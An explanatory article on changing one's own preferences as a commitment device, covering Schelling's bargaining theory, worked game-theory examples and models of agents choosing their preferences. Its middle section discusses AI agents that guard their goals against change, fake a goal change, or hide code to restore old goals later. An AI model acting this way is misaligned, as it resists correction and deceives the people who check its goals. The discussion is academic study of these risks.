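# Changing One's Own Preferences as a Commitment Device

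## Commitment, credibility and preferences

A commitment is a step that an agent, whether a person, firm, state or machine, takes now to fix, or make much more likely, how it will act later. Most commitments change the agent's surroundings, as when a general burns the bridge behind his own army or a borrower signs a contract that a court will enforce. An agent can also commit itself by changing what it wants. A shopkeeper may come to hate thieves so much that he will chase one whatever the harm to himself, while his neighbour gives chase only if it seems worthwhile. A thief who knows both men will rob the neighbour, so the shopkeeper gains from a preference that looks like a handicap.

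The economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of the logic in the 1950s, with haggling, strikes and nuclear deterrence in mind. Later writers applied it to emotions such as anger, to hired delegates, and to artificial agents that can rewrite their own goals. Changing one's own preferences as a commitment device is in tension with the common presumption that an agent should protect its goals from change, because a future self with different goals will not pursue the present ones.

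The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes the field as the study of how rational players, each with their own preferences, together produce outcomes that perhaps none of them intended. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, treat a preference as a mental state that compares two alternatives and helps to cause the choice between them. Many economists use the word only as shorthand for a pattern of choices. Under either definition, game theorists represent preferences as payoffs, which are numbers that are higher for outcomes a player prefers.

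A player's best response is the action that gives that player the best outcome, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the rest. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives a simple example. Two people each choose to be friendly or aggressive toward the other. If both are friendly they get 50 each, and if both are aggressive they get 20 each. If only one is friendly, that person gets 0 and the aggressor gets 40. Each player does best by matching the other, since being friendly to a friendly partner yields 50 rather than 40, and being aggressive toward an aggressive one yields 20 rather than 0. Mutual friendliness and mutual aggression are therefore both equilibria. Which one the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do, and commitments work by influencing those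 expectations.

### Strength from limits

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), he recalled that he had the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding text of game theory, then saw it at work in foreign-aid negotiations before he wrote about it.

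His best-known illustration is a house sale. A house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer announces that he will pay $16,000 and no more. The seller has no reason to believe him, since at $19,000 he would still gain by buying. Now suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, in full view of the seller, that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $16,001 the house would cost him $21,001, which is more than it is worth to him. The seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer has made himself worse off at every price above $16,000, and for that reason he does not have to pay one. (A seller who had already bound himself to $19,000 in the same way would have turned the tables.)

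Schelling distinguished an ordinary commitment, which fixes an action, from a threat, which fixes a reaction. Someone who makes a threat declares that he will respond to a certain act in a way he would plainly prefer to avoid if the act took place. Schelling called the declaration a warning if the speaker would want to respond that way in any case, as when a landowner tells a trespasser that he will call the police. A promise binds its maker to do something that the other party welcomes, and it matters whenever the maker would otherwise be tempted to cheat. Threats usually need to be accompanied by promises, because an adversary who expects to be struck either way has no reason to comply. Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, argues that the deterrent value of a threat is proportional to the probability that the threatener will strike if provoked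 minus the probability that it will strike without provocation.

A threat or promise is credible when others expect the agent to carry it out because the agent will want to when the time comes. Most of the difficulty is in ensuring that the agent will want to.

### The attack game

An attacker decides whether to attack. If it attacks, a defender decides whether to retaliate. The payoffs are these:

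| Outcome | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, no retaliation | 3 | -4 |
| Attack, retaliation | -5 | -6 |

The defender would like to threaten retaliation. If the attacker believed the threat, it would expect -5 from attacking and 0 from staying at home, so it would stay at home. But the threat is not credible if the defender cares only about these payoffs, as backward induction (reasoning from the last move to the first) shows. Once attacked, the defender gets -4 from doing nothing and -6 from retaliating, so it does nothing. The attacker can foresee this, so it expects 3 from attacking and 0 from staying at home. It attacks, and the defender ends with -4. Myerson describes the broader problem that once the other side has acted, a player has no general reason to carry out threats or promises whose only value lay in influencing that action.

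Backward reasoning is needed here because the Nash test alone is too weak. "No attack, and retaliate if attacked" passes the test because the attacker does best to hold off if it expects retaliation, and the defender loses nothing by planning to retaliate as long as no attack comes. The defender would abandon the plan only if attacked. Myerson credits Schelling's book with drawing John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who built much of the modern theory of such games, to these questions.

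Some game theorists had held that a threat is plausible when it will hurt the other side more than it hurts the threatener. Schelling rejected this, as does Slantchev (2014) in *National Security Strategy*, because a credible threat need not meet this condition. The attack game shows that meeting it is not enough either. Retaliation would lower the attacker's payoff by 8, from 3 to -5, and the defender's by only 2, from -4 to -6. The threat is still not credible, because the defender is better off not retaliating.

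### Three ways to commit

The defender can remove the option of doing nothing, for example by installing a machine that retaliates automatically and nobody can switch off. The attacker can then no longer get the outcome worth 3 to it, so it does not attack. Schelling gives the everyday example of a driver who approaches a crossing too fast to stop, so the other car has to yield.

The defender can instead attach an outside penalty to doing nothing, as the house buyer did with his bet. If it must forfeit *p* whenever it fails to retaliate, then after an attack it compares -4 - *p* with -6, and it retaliates if *p* is greater than 2. A smaller penalty doesn't change its choice. Schelling used a similar example to show that a commitment backed by too small a fine is a loss to whoever makes it.

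The remaining way is to change what the defender wants. Suppose it acquires a taste for revenge, so that retaliating brings satisfaction worth *r* in addition to the material payoff. After an attack, it gets -6 + *r* if it retaliates and -4 if it doesn't, so it prefers to retaliate whenever *r* is above 2. The threat has become a warning in Schelling's sense. An attacker that knows this expects -5 from attacking and 0 from not attacking, so it does not attack. The defender gets 0 instead of -4 and never has to retaliate.

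The three devices are interchangeable in the calculations, but they differ in what can undo them. Schelling noticed that the seller of the house might find the man who holds the bet and pay him a modest sum to cancel it, which would reopen the bargaining. No outsider can be paid to cancel a changed desire. But the attacker can't see a changed desire as he could a bet or a machine, so he needs some other reason to believe in it.

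Schelling's commitment devices include removing one's options, worsening one's own payoffs, and delegation, which means handing a decision to a person or machine whose preferences may differ from one's own. He did not list changing one's own desires, but delegation comes close, since in both cases the final choice reflects preferences other than one's original ones. In one of his examples, a player called Column moves first and another, Row, moves second. Column can predict Row's reply and exploit it, so Row gets only 1. If Row irrevocably hands the reply to a third party who gains from answering differently, Column foresees the new answer and changes its own move, and Row gets 5. Row still keeps 3 if it has to pay the agent's reward of 2 itself. Schelling remarked that a rational player may do well to pick irrational agents, and in the same sentence that it can be rational to destroy one's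 own rationality.

He came even closer in the 1956 essay. He wrote that someone making a threat might pretend to a desire for revenge strong enough to outweigh the damage to himself, but that this is probably easiest for "the truly revengeful." He took the desire as given and did not say whether someone without it would benefit from acquiring it.

### Plans, bluffs and reputations

The preference changes that matter here are changes in final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. Other changes can look the same from outside. Strohmaier and Messerli separate fundamental changes in preference from those that happen because someone has learned a new fact. A scholar who wants to fill a gap in the literature, and discovers that a certain book is missing, will start to want to write that book, but the original aim stays the same. Similarly, a defender who learns that retaliation would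 harm it less than it had thought becomes more willing to strike back only because its information has changed. Strohmaier and Messerli think that fundamental change does happen, though some philosophers suspect that all apparent changes in preference come from new information.

Planning to do something commits you less firmly than wanting to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* retells a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You would receive the money before the time for drinking, and you would keep it whether or not you drank. Most people would gladly drink the toxin for a million dollars, but by the afternoon drinking it will bring only the illness. You know this at midnight, so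 it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink. Someone who had come to want the toxin could intend to drink it without difficulty. A defender who merely resolves to retaliate faces the same problem as you do. Once the attack has come, the resolution has failed to deter it, and the defender still does better with -4 than with -6.

An agent who bluffs changes only what they say. The buyer who announces $16,000 without placing a bet is bluffing, and so is a calm defender who acts enraged. Schelling advised the buyer to "make it true," reasoning that true claims are generally easier to prove than false ones.

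Reputation is harder to distinguish from changed preferences, because an agent with a reputation at stake really will carry out threats at a loss to itself. Myerson shows how this works with fixed preferences. Two players first play a game where each gets 30 if both are friendly, but either can get 50 by turning aggressive while the other stays friendly. They then play the friendly-or-aggressive game described earlier. Suppose each expects friendliness in the second round if both were friendly in the first, and aggression otherwise. Turning aggressive in the first round then gains a player 20 but loses it 30 in the second (20 instead of 50), so both stay friendly. The prospect of the second round changes their behaviour without changing their preferences. Similarly, an insurance company that goes to court over a trivial claim may seem spiteful, but on Schelling's account it is protecting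 its position in the next case.

The attack game has no next round and nobody is watching, so the defender has no later dealings to protect by retaliating. If it would still retaliate, its preferences have changed.

### Scoring the result

Once an agent can change its wants, "better off" becomes ambiguous. Myerson gives this as a reason why economists usually hold preferences fixed. A theorist who let them vary could claim to solve poverty by teaching the poor to love it. Similarly, a defender who learned to enjoy being plundered would be content after every attack, but this would not be a successful defence.

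When an agent changes its own preferences, its adopted preferences predict how it will behave afterwards, but its original preferences are the standard for judging whether the change was wise. Suppose a defender's original preferences give it -6 for retaliating against an attack, -4 for doing nothing and 0 if the attacker is deterred. Without a taste for revenge, it would be attacked and do nothing. If it acquires a taste for revenge worth 3, retaliating is worth -3 to it and doing nothing is still worth -4, so it would retaliate. By its original preferences, the defender gains 4 from the change if the attacker is deterred. If the attacker strikes anyway, through error or because it never noticed the change, the defender scores -6 and loses 2, however satisfying it finds the revenge.

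The rule also clarifies a move that Schelling considered and dismissed. The buyer likes the house because it is near his business, but he could move the business away so that the house really was worth only $16,000 to him. The seller would then have to lower the price. Schelling pointed out that this is no better than paying the higher price. The buyer's preferences haven't changed, and he now owns a house in the wrong place. Suppose instead that he leaves the business where it is and stops valuing a short commute. The seller faces the same $16,000 limit, but by his original preferences the buyer has paid $16,000 for a house worth $20,000.

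A useful taste for revenge can become too strong. With *r* between 2 and 6, the defender will retaliate if attacked but still prefers peace. Above 6, it prefers an attack followed by revenge to no attack at all, because -6 + *r* is greater than 0. This does no harm in the attack game, where the defender cannot start a fight. A defender that could provoke one would now want to, even though the result would be worth -6 by its original preferences. Neighbours who saw this would have less reason to leave it alone, because Myerson's second probability, that of being struck without having given offence, would have risen along with the first.

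## When changing a goal serves it better than keeping it

Judged by its original preferences, an agent seems to have good reason not to change them. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an agent is more likely to act on its present final goals in the future if it still has them then, so it has a reason now to prevent them from changing. Bostrom called this goal-content integrity and expected intelligent agents with very different goals to seek it. He thought that for software, keeping the goal is in a sense more basic than survival, because a program that can copy itself has little reason to care about any one copy as long as something keeps pursuing the goal.

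Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, illustrate the argument with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can reason at least as broadly as a person. A utility function assigns a payoff to every outcome.) Suppose the machine considers switching its goal to making thumbtacks. Because it hasn't switched yet, it will judge both goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and will usually keep the old one.

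The same reasoning suggests that such a machine would not give itself an easier goal just to enjoy succeeding at it, because that would be a failure by its old goal. Miller and colleagues say that if a machine did tamper with the meter that records its success, we should conclude that we had been wrong about its goal, which had been a high reading all along.

### The exceptions

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that self-improving machines would protect their utility functions, with three exceptions. A machine might have a preference about the form of its own utility function. It might delete a part that takes up a lot of memory. Or it might add a term that rewards revenge, even when taking revenge harms the machine, and reveal the addition to deter an opponent from attacking. The same taste for revenge saves the defender in the attack game.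 Omohundro added that the strategy is complicated because the opponent has to believe the revelation.

He presented the argument at a conference that March. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he credited the revenge case to the researcher Carl Shulman. He found that case more interesting than the other two, but still classed all three as "odd cases" and expected machines to preserve their utility functions otherwise.

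Bostrom discussed the idea at greater length, under the heading of social signalling. He described an agent that misses out on good deals because potential partners can't trust it to keep its side. The agent might adopt honouring its earlier commitments as a final goal and let others verify that it has done so. Shulman's example involves a threat and Bostrom's a promise, but the mechanism is the same, because in both cases others use the agent's goals to predict its behaviour.

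Bostrom distinguished this from cases where others care what an agent's goals are, and the agent changes them to please or frustrate those people. He also pointed out that humans sometimes change their final goals willingly. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to love the child for its own sake later, even if they don't yet value it or like children. That change can be worthwhile even if nobody else responds to it, so it isn't a commitment device.

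### Why not simply act the part?

Miller and colleagues give three conditions that they think cover most cases in which an AGI would want to change its utility function:

1. It expects to do better, as measured by its old utility function, if it makes the change.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Others can observe its utility function, at least in part.

The first condition determines whether changing a goal serves it better than keeping it, and meeting that condition usually requires meeting the other two. A machine that quickly became the most powerful agent in existence would not meet the second condition, so it would probably keep its goals.

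They then raise a puzzle about the first condition. Suppose the agent would serve its old goal better by acting as if it had the new one. It could act that way without changing its goal. The best behaviour for the old goal is by definition at least as good for that goal as any other, so it is hard to see what a new goal could add.

Changing a goal can itself be part of the best behaviour for achieving it. In one example, a villain holds a gun to your head and has a scanner that reads your utility function. Unless you change that function, he will shoot you and then destroy everything you value. You can't satisfy him by behaving as if you had changed it, because he isn't looking at your actions.

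The villain is an extreme case because he demands the new goal directly, but the same result holds in the attack game, where nobody makes such a demand. A calm defender and a vengeful one can both follow the rule "retaliate if attacked." The attacker sees that the first has calm preferences, expects no retaliation and attacks. If the calm defender then retaliates as planned, it gets -6, while the vengeful defender is not attacked and gets 0.

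In symbols, let *U* be the original preferences and *V* the adopted ones. Let *a*(*V*) be what others do when they see *V*, and *b* the way an agent with *V* behaves. Adopting *V* is worth *U*(*a*(*V*), *b*), while imitating it is worth only *U*(*a*(*U*), *b*). The agent's own behaviour is the same in both expressions, so any advantage has to come from the difference between *a*(*V*) and *a*(*U*). (A calm defender that could hold to its plan, and could show that it would, would get the advantage without changing its goals.)

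If nobody reads an agent's goal, the agent can act as if it had changed the goal instead of actually changing it. Bostrom considers an agent that treats its own choices as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose. Such an agent might become altruistic toward them because that would be evidence that they had become altruistic too. But he notes that it could get an equivalent result by choosing at each moment as if it were altruistic.

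In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) list goal change as one way artificial agents may differ from human players. An agent with preferences *U* might choose different preferences for the next period because it expects its future self to satisfy *U* better with them. They raise this as a possibility for economists to study. They also report that recent work has challenged the idea that large language models, which today's AI agents run on, have stable preferences at all.

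### Choosing preferences before the game

In the working paper *Choosing one's preferences* (2013), the economist Guilhem Lecouteux built a model in which players choose their preferences before they play. He developed it further in *Micro-microfoundations* (2017). Each player starts with an original payoff, chooses the preferences that will guide its actions, and then sees what the others have chosen. Everyone then acts on their chosen preferences, but how well they do is measured by their original payoffs. Lecouteux assumes that players have some means of keeping the preferences they choose, such as a contract.

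In the following game, Row chooses Up or Down and Column chooses Left or Right. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own. Each cell lists Row's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Up is a dominant action for Row, meaning that it is better for Row whatever Column does. Column therefore expects Up and plays Left, and Row gets 2. Row would prefer Column to play Right, but Column will do that only if it expects Down. Announcing Down wouldn't be credible, because if Column believed the announcement and played Right, Row would switch to Up and get 4.

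Now suppose Row acquires a liking for Down worth 2. Down then gives Row 3 against Left and 5 against Right, while Up still gives it 2 and 4. Down is now dominant, so Column plays Right. The outcome is worth 5 to Row under its new preferences, but 2 of that comes from the new liking and doesn't count. By Row's original preferences, its payoff rises from 2 to 3. Column's payoff also rises, from 1 to 2. Any liking worth more than 1 would have had the same effect.

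Row's 3 is its leader payoff, the payoff it would get if it could fix its action before Column responds. Economists also call this the Stackelberg payoff, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied firms that move before their rivals. The method works in other games too. The agent finds the action it would most like to fix in advance and acquires a preference for it strong enough to make it dominant. The other player sees this and plays its best response. If there is only one best response, the agent is sure of its leader payoff.

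If Column has several best responses, Row can end up worse off by changing its preferences. Suppose Column's payoff at Down-Left were 2 instead of 0. Column would then be indifferent between Left and Right when it expected Down. If Column played Left, Row would get 1, less than the 2 it would have got by keeping its original preferences.

Row's possible gains are also limited. Row would most like the 4 at Up-Right, but it can't get there by changing its own preferences, because Right is not Column's best response to Up. When the two move at the same time and Column correctly predicts what Row will do, Row's choice of preferences can only select among Column's best responses.

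Lecouteux illustrates the method with two firms that sell the same product and choose how much to make. For example, suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production is free. If both firms maximise profit, each makes 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16. Now suppose one firm wants to beat its rival, so it maximises its own profit minus the rival's. If it makes *q* units and the rival makes *r*, the difference is (*q* - *r*)(12 - *q* - *r*), which is greatest when *q* is 6, whatever *r* is. The rival's best response is to make 3. The price falls to 3 and the rival earns 9, while the competitive firm earns 18, which is 2 more than it earned when it maximised only its own profit.

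In other games, a player can gain by becoming kinder. Suppose two partners put efforts *x* and *y* into a project, and each one's payoff is *x* + *y* + *xy* minus the square of their own effort. If each cares only about their own payoff, both choose an effort of 1 and get 2. Now suppose one of them comes to care about the other's payoff, giving it 0.6 times the weight she gives her own. She chooses an effort of 2, and her partner responds with 1.5. By her original preferences she now gets 2.5 instead of 2, though her partner gains more, getting 4.25.

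The examples differ in how the other side reacts. The rival firm produces less when it expects its competitor to produce more, while the partner works harder when he expects her to work harder. Lecouteux finds that when only one player can commit, that player generally does best with competitive preferences in games like the firms' and with cooperative preferences in games like the partners', which economists call supermodular.

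### Where a new taste backfires

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1, though both would prefer 3.

Suppose one player acquires a taste for cooperating worth 2, and the other player sees it. Cooperating is now dominant for the changed player, which gets 5 rather than 4 if the other cooperates and 2 rather than 1 if the other defects. But the other player's best response is still to defect, which is the response the changed player least wanted. By its original preferences, the changed player's payoff falls from 1 to 0. Its leader payoff in this game is only 1, which it was already getting.

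A conditional taste does better if the player who has it moves second. A player that acquires a liking worth 2 for cooperating with a cooperator, but none for cooperating with a defector, will want to match the other player's move. If they move at the same time, both still defect, because the other player does better by defecting and the changed player expects this. If the changed player moves second, the other cooperates, knowing that cooperation will bring it 3 and defection 1. The changed player then cooperates too and gets 3 by its original preferences, though those preferences would have led it to defect at that point and take 4.

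Schelling's distinction between fixing an action and fixing a reaction also applies to preferences. An unconditional preference for an action has the same effect as moving first. A conditional preference, such as the defender's taste for revenge, affects behavior only after the other side has acted. Artificial agents may not have to wait for the other side to act. Hadfield and Koh describe work by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz in which programs condition their play on one another's source code, which makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

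### When players gain

In *Choosing one's preferences*, Lecouteux shows that players commit themselves by changing their preferences whenever a game has a Stackelberg equilibrium that is not a Nash equilibrium. A Stackelberg equilibrium is the outcome when one player leads and the other responds. Down-Right in the table is one, and it isn't a Nash equilibrium because Row would rather switch to Up. In the prisoner's dilemma, the leader can do no better than mutual defection, which is already the Nash equilibrium.

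The reason for the condition is that the follower in a Stackelberg equilibrium is already playing a best response. If the outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, the leader must be the one who would want to change its action after the follower has responded. A new preference helps by removing that temptation.

Changing a goal can also help when the leader's outcome is already a Nash equilibrium, if the players might otherwise reach a worse one. In *Micro-microfoundations*, Lecouteux gives a simplified account of the negotiations over Greek debt. Athens decides whether to adopt austerity measures, and Brussels decides whether to give aid. Athens gets 3 from aid without austerity, 2 from both, 1 from austerity alone and 0 from neither, which means default. Brussels gets 1, 2, 3 and 0 in the same order. Aid without austerity and austerity without aid are both equilibria. If Athens cares so much about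 its election promise that it would refuse austerity whether or not it gets aid, Brussels does best to give aid, and Athens gets 3.

Greece's finance minister, Yanis Varoufakis, wrote at the time that the point of the talks was to "forge new motives," and Lecouteux thinks he was probably sincere. But the commitment was the minister's, not the state's, and Greece adopted an austerity plan after he resigned. Lecouteux explains that Varoufakis's position had become a minority one in the government.

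The second half of the theorem is less encouraging, because when players choose their preferences, there is always at least one equilibrium choice that leads to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. In the table, suppose Column can also change its preferences and makes Left its dominant strategy. Row then gets 2 from Up and 1 from Down, so preferring Down would only hurt it. As long as Row plays Up, Column can't improve on Left either. They end at Up-Left, as they would if neither could change.

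In the 2017 model, where players can give weight to one another's payoffs, Lecouteux finds that at least one player will gain by departing from its original preferences, except when nobody would benefit from moving first or when the players' interests are perfectly aligned or perfectly opposed. He proves this for games with smoothly varying actions and a single equilibrium, though he thinks the argument applies more widely.

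### Choosing the right taste

Miller and colleagues apply their three conditions to a range of interactions, and several examples show how hard it can be to choose a preference that does only what the agent wants. Suppose two agents have to split $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. An agent that would hate to accept less than $80 will probably get $80, but two such agents would both get nothing. An agent might also make itself hate giving in to blackmail, to deter blackmailers. But it would first have to define blackmail in a way that excludes ordinary sales. A barista who withholds a coffee until the customer pays $3.95 also backs a demand with a refusal, so an agent that resisted every such demand could not buy anything.

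Even a preference for honesty can leave an agent worse off. Suppose an agent has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and only raid the fields if unsure which it is. If everyone knows the agent can lie, its claims carry no information, so it always suffers a raid. If everyone knows it can't lie, it will say so when the castle is strong, and the attacker will infer from silence that the castle is weak. Let *c* be the loss from a raid and *d* the loss from destruction. The agent that can lie loses *c* every time, while the honest one loses *d* half the time, so honesty is worse whenever *c* is less than half of *d*.

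The mere ability to rewrite its goals can also make an agent less trusted. Agents normally keep their word partly to protect their reputations. One with this ability has less to lose by breaking a promise, because it can make itself trustworthy again afterward, so others will rely less on its reputation. They may also become suspicious if it could bind itself to honesty but doesn't. Miller and colleagues compare this to a spell that compels the caster to tell the truth. If people could cast it before a first date or a trial, not casting it would look like an admission that they had something to hide.

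An agent would often do best by pretending to change its goals. Others know this and will look for evidence that is hard to fake. The agent could also change sincerely but hide a program that later restores its old goals. After the change, it would no longer want them back, so it would use resources to search for anything its earlier self might have hidden. Miller and colleagues conclude that the resources used in this search, and others' distrust because such a program might exist, make changing one's goals less valuable.

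A series of changes can also defeat an agent's original goal, even though each change serves the goal the agent has at the time. For example, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that values paperclips and thumbtacks equally because it expects to get more of what it originally wanted. They then meet a stronger agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Under their mixed goal, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree, and the former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips.

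The agent could have prevented this by including in its first change a strong aversion to any later change that would be worse by its original goal. Miller and colleagues think agents would usually take this precaution. But a partner will put less trust in the agent's new preference for thumbtacks if the agent's original goal of making paperclips still determines which later changes it will accept.

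### Does competition make goals alike?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Miller and colleagues accept a weak version, on which each pairing is possible in some environment, but reject a strong version, on which each pairing is possible in any environment. A more intelligent agent will see more clearly which goals would earn it better treatment, so among powerful rivals its goals will come to depend on its intelligence.

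They argue that fierce competition might lead agents to give up nearly all of their original goals and converge on almost the same utility function. They imagine agents who meet in random pairs each day and play a game resembling the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents can rely on cooperation only if their utility functions show that each will cooperate with a partner who does the same. Let *p* be the share of an agent's utility function devoted to influencing others in this way, while the rest serves its original goals. If a higher *p* always brings more resources, and many agents are close to starvation, competition will push *p* toward 1. They compare this to the perfectly competitive markets of economic theory, where profit falls to zero.

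The argument assumes that many agents compete for limited resources they need to survive, that falling slightly behind is fatal, that all have the same technology, and that they don't coordinate to limit the competition. It also assumes that giving influence more weight always brings more resources, which is doubtful. In the attack game, a taste for revenge just strong enough to deter the attacker works as well as a stronger one. If influence depends on passing a threshold like this, an agent can pass it and keep the rest of its goals.

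The assumption about coordination is also fragile. Miller and colleagues concede that agents with similar goals might find it easier to cooperate, in which case convergence would weaken the competition that produced it. But similar goals do not guarantee cooperation, since two agents that each care only about their own survival still conflict. Two years before Bostrom's paper, Shulman (2010) pointed out in a seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, that software is easy to copy, and described pressures that would favour groups of related programs organised somewhat like social insects. Agents in such a group would coordinate from the start.

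Miller and colleagues also show that there need not be a single best utility function. In their example, agents can be Aggressive or Passive. An Aggressive agent gets its way against a Passive one, but two Aggressive agents waste their resources fighting. The more Aggressive agents there are, the better it is to be Passive, so the population settles into a mixture of both. They therefore call convergence "merely a possibility." They also doubt that the original goal would vanish completely. A paperclip maximiser that changed its goal only when it expected this to produce more paperclips would still give them some weight, and even a small share of a vast agent's resources could produce an enormous number.

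## Threats and bargaining: preferring to punish or to refuse

People can benefit from a taste for revenge without ever having planned to acquire one. In *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1984) argued that ordinary emotions can serve as a commitment. Someone in a rage will accept a loss to hurt whoever caused it, which makes their threats credible. The paper is better known in the version that appeared in a 1987 book on evolution.

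Hirshleifer (1993), in *The Affections and the Passions*, divided these emotions into affections, which are lasting attitudes of goodwill or ill will toward particular people, and passions, which are reactions to a friendly or unfriendly act. He thought either could get a self-interested person to cooperate, within limits. But he added that emotional people can survive in evolutionary competition with self-interested ones only if they gain in material payoff, not just in how they feel. If a defender originally cares only about material payoffs, this test is the same as judging the change in its preferences by its original preferences.

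### The cost of failed deterrence

In the attack game, the vengeful defender never has to retaliate, because the attacker notices its taste for revenge and doesn't attack. Other attackers might not notice it, or might value the prize enough to attack anyway. For example, an attacker that would gain 9 from an unopposed attack, rather than 3, would still gain 1 after losing 8 to retaliation.

Suppose a share *q* of attackers will attack whatever the defender is like, while the rest stay at home if they expect retaliation. All of them attack a calm defender, which doesn't retaliate and gets -4. A vengeful defender gets 0 when an attacker stays at home and -6 when one attacks, for an average of -6*q*. Becoming vengeful therefore helps the defender only if *q* is below 2/3. For example, the vengeful defender averages -3 if half of the attackers attack regardless, but -4.5 if three quarters do.

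The threshold is this high because retaliating leaves the defender only 2 worse off than doing nothing. If retaliation started a war that left the defender with -40, its average payoff would be -40*q*, and the change would benefit it only if fewer than one attacker in ten attacked regardless. A defender that threatens something ruinous to itself needs its deterrence to be much more reliable.

Peaceful neighbours don't affect the calculation, because they leave both kinds of defender alone. The defender gains 4 from the change for each attacker it deters and loses 2 for each attacker it fails to deter. So the change benefits the defender if it deters more than one attacker for every two it fails to deter.

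The defender can't avoid the loss by arranging to lose the taste for retaliation once attacked. An attacker that foresaw this would expect no retaliation, and the defender would be back at -4. Whether it is rational to retaliate after an attack is a separate question from whether it was wise to acquire the taste.

### Sparing those who comply

The payoffs in the attack game determine how much restraint a threat needs. Suppose the attacker believes the defender will strike with probability *x* if attacked and *y* if left alone. A strike lowers the attacker's payoff by 8 in either case. Attacking is then worth 3 - 8*x* to the attacker, and staying at home is worth -8*y*, so it stays at home only if *x* - *y* is greater than 3/8. A defender that always retaliates, but also strikes peaceful neighbours 70 percent of the time, fails to deter attack because its neighbours expect -5 if they attack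 and -5.6 if they don't.

A defender has a reason to prefer anger to hatred. Suppose it comes to hate the attacker and counts each unit the attacker loses as half a unit gained. If it retaliates, it loses 2 and the attacker loses 8, so it now sees a net gain of 2 and will retaliate. But if it can strike first with the same losses on both sides, it will see the same gain in hitting an attacker that has stayed at home. The attacker then expects -8 from staying at home and -5 from attacking, so it attacks. In Hirshleifer's terms, hatred is an affection, and the defender needed a passion such as anger, which only an attack would set off.

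Myerson describes the two requirements as resolve when provoked and restraint when accommodated. He thinks weak countries have more trouble convincing others of their resolve, because war is so dangerous for them, while powerful countries have more trouble convincing others of their restraint. Restraint alone may even be enough to prevent an attack. An adversary sometimes plans an attack only to punish something the defender did earlier and deter a repeat. If the defender can credibly promise not to repeat the offence, the adversary no longer has a reason to attack.

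Unpredictability is a poor substitute for a preference for revenge. Myerson accepts that a country might want others to think it insensitive to the costs of war, which he says could be called a kind of "rational craziness." But he thinks others should be as sure as possible about what would provoke the country and how severely it would respond. If it seems likely to start a war for no clear reason, its allies may become frightened and look for protection elsewhere.

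Schiller's *Is that a threat?* quotes President Richard Nixon on his "Madman Theory." Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to believe that his obsession with communism might lead him to do anything to end the war, including use nuclear weapons. He expected them to beg for peace within days. Myerson's reasoning implies that this could work only if they also believed he would hold back once they negotiated.

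The defender must also decide what should provoke its anger. Myerson warns that no finite number of words can exactly define the behaviour a country wants to prevent, so an adversary may find something just as harmful that falls outside the definition. He suggests grading the response, so that any improvement in the adversary's behaviour brings better treatment. But he thinks it is generally best to state broad principles and let sympathetic observers interpret them. An agent that writes its own preferences would face the same problem when defining what counts as an attack.

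### Refusing to give in

An agent can also change its preferences to protect itself from threats. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) describes a case he calls "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery." A man breaks into a house and hears the owner call the police, who can't arrive for at least fifteen minutes. He orders the owner to open a safe full of gold and threatens to start shooting the owner's children, one by one, unless he has the gold within five minutes.

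The owner sees that handing over the gold would be a mistake. The family could describe the robber's car to the police, so he might well kill them all before driving away. Ignoring the threat would also be a mistake, because the robber might kill one child to show that he was serious.

The owner has read *The Strategy of Conflict* and has a drug within reach that makes people very irrational for a short time. He drinks some before the robber can stop him, and is soon reeling about the room. "Go ahead," he says. "I love my children. So please kill them." The robber tries torture, and the owner cries out that it is agony and asks him to continue. Nothing the robber does can now get the safe open, so all he can do is flee before the police arrive. He also has less reason to kill the owner, who no longer seems likely to write down the number of the car. The owner might harm his children himself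 while the drug lasts, but he has no gun, and the danger from the robber was much greater.

Part of the robber's problem is that the owner can't trust him to spare the family if he gets what he wants, though the owner has no doubt that the robber is willing to shoot. The drug solves a different problem, which is that the robber can use the owner's love for his children to influence him.

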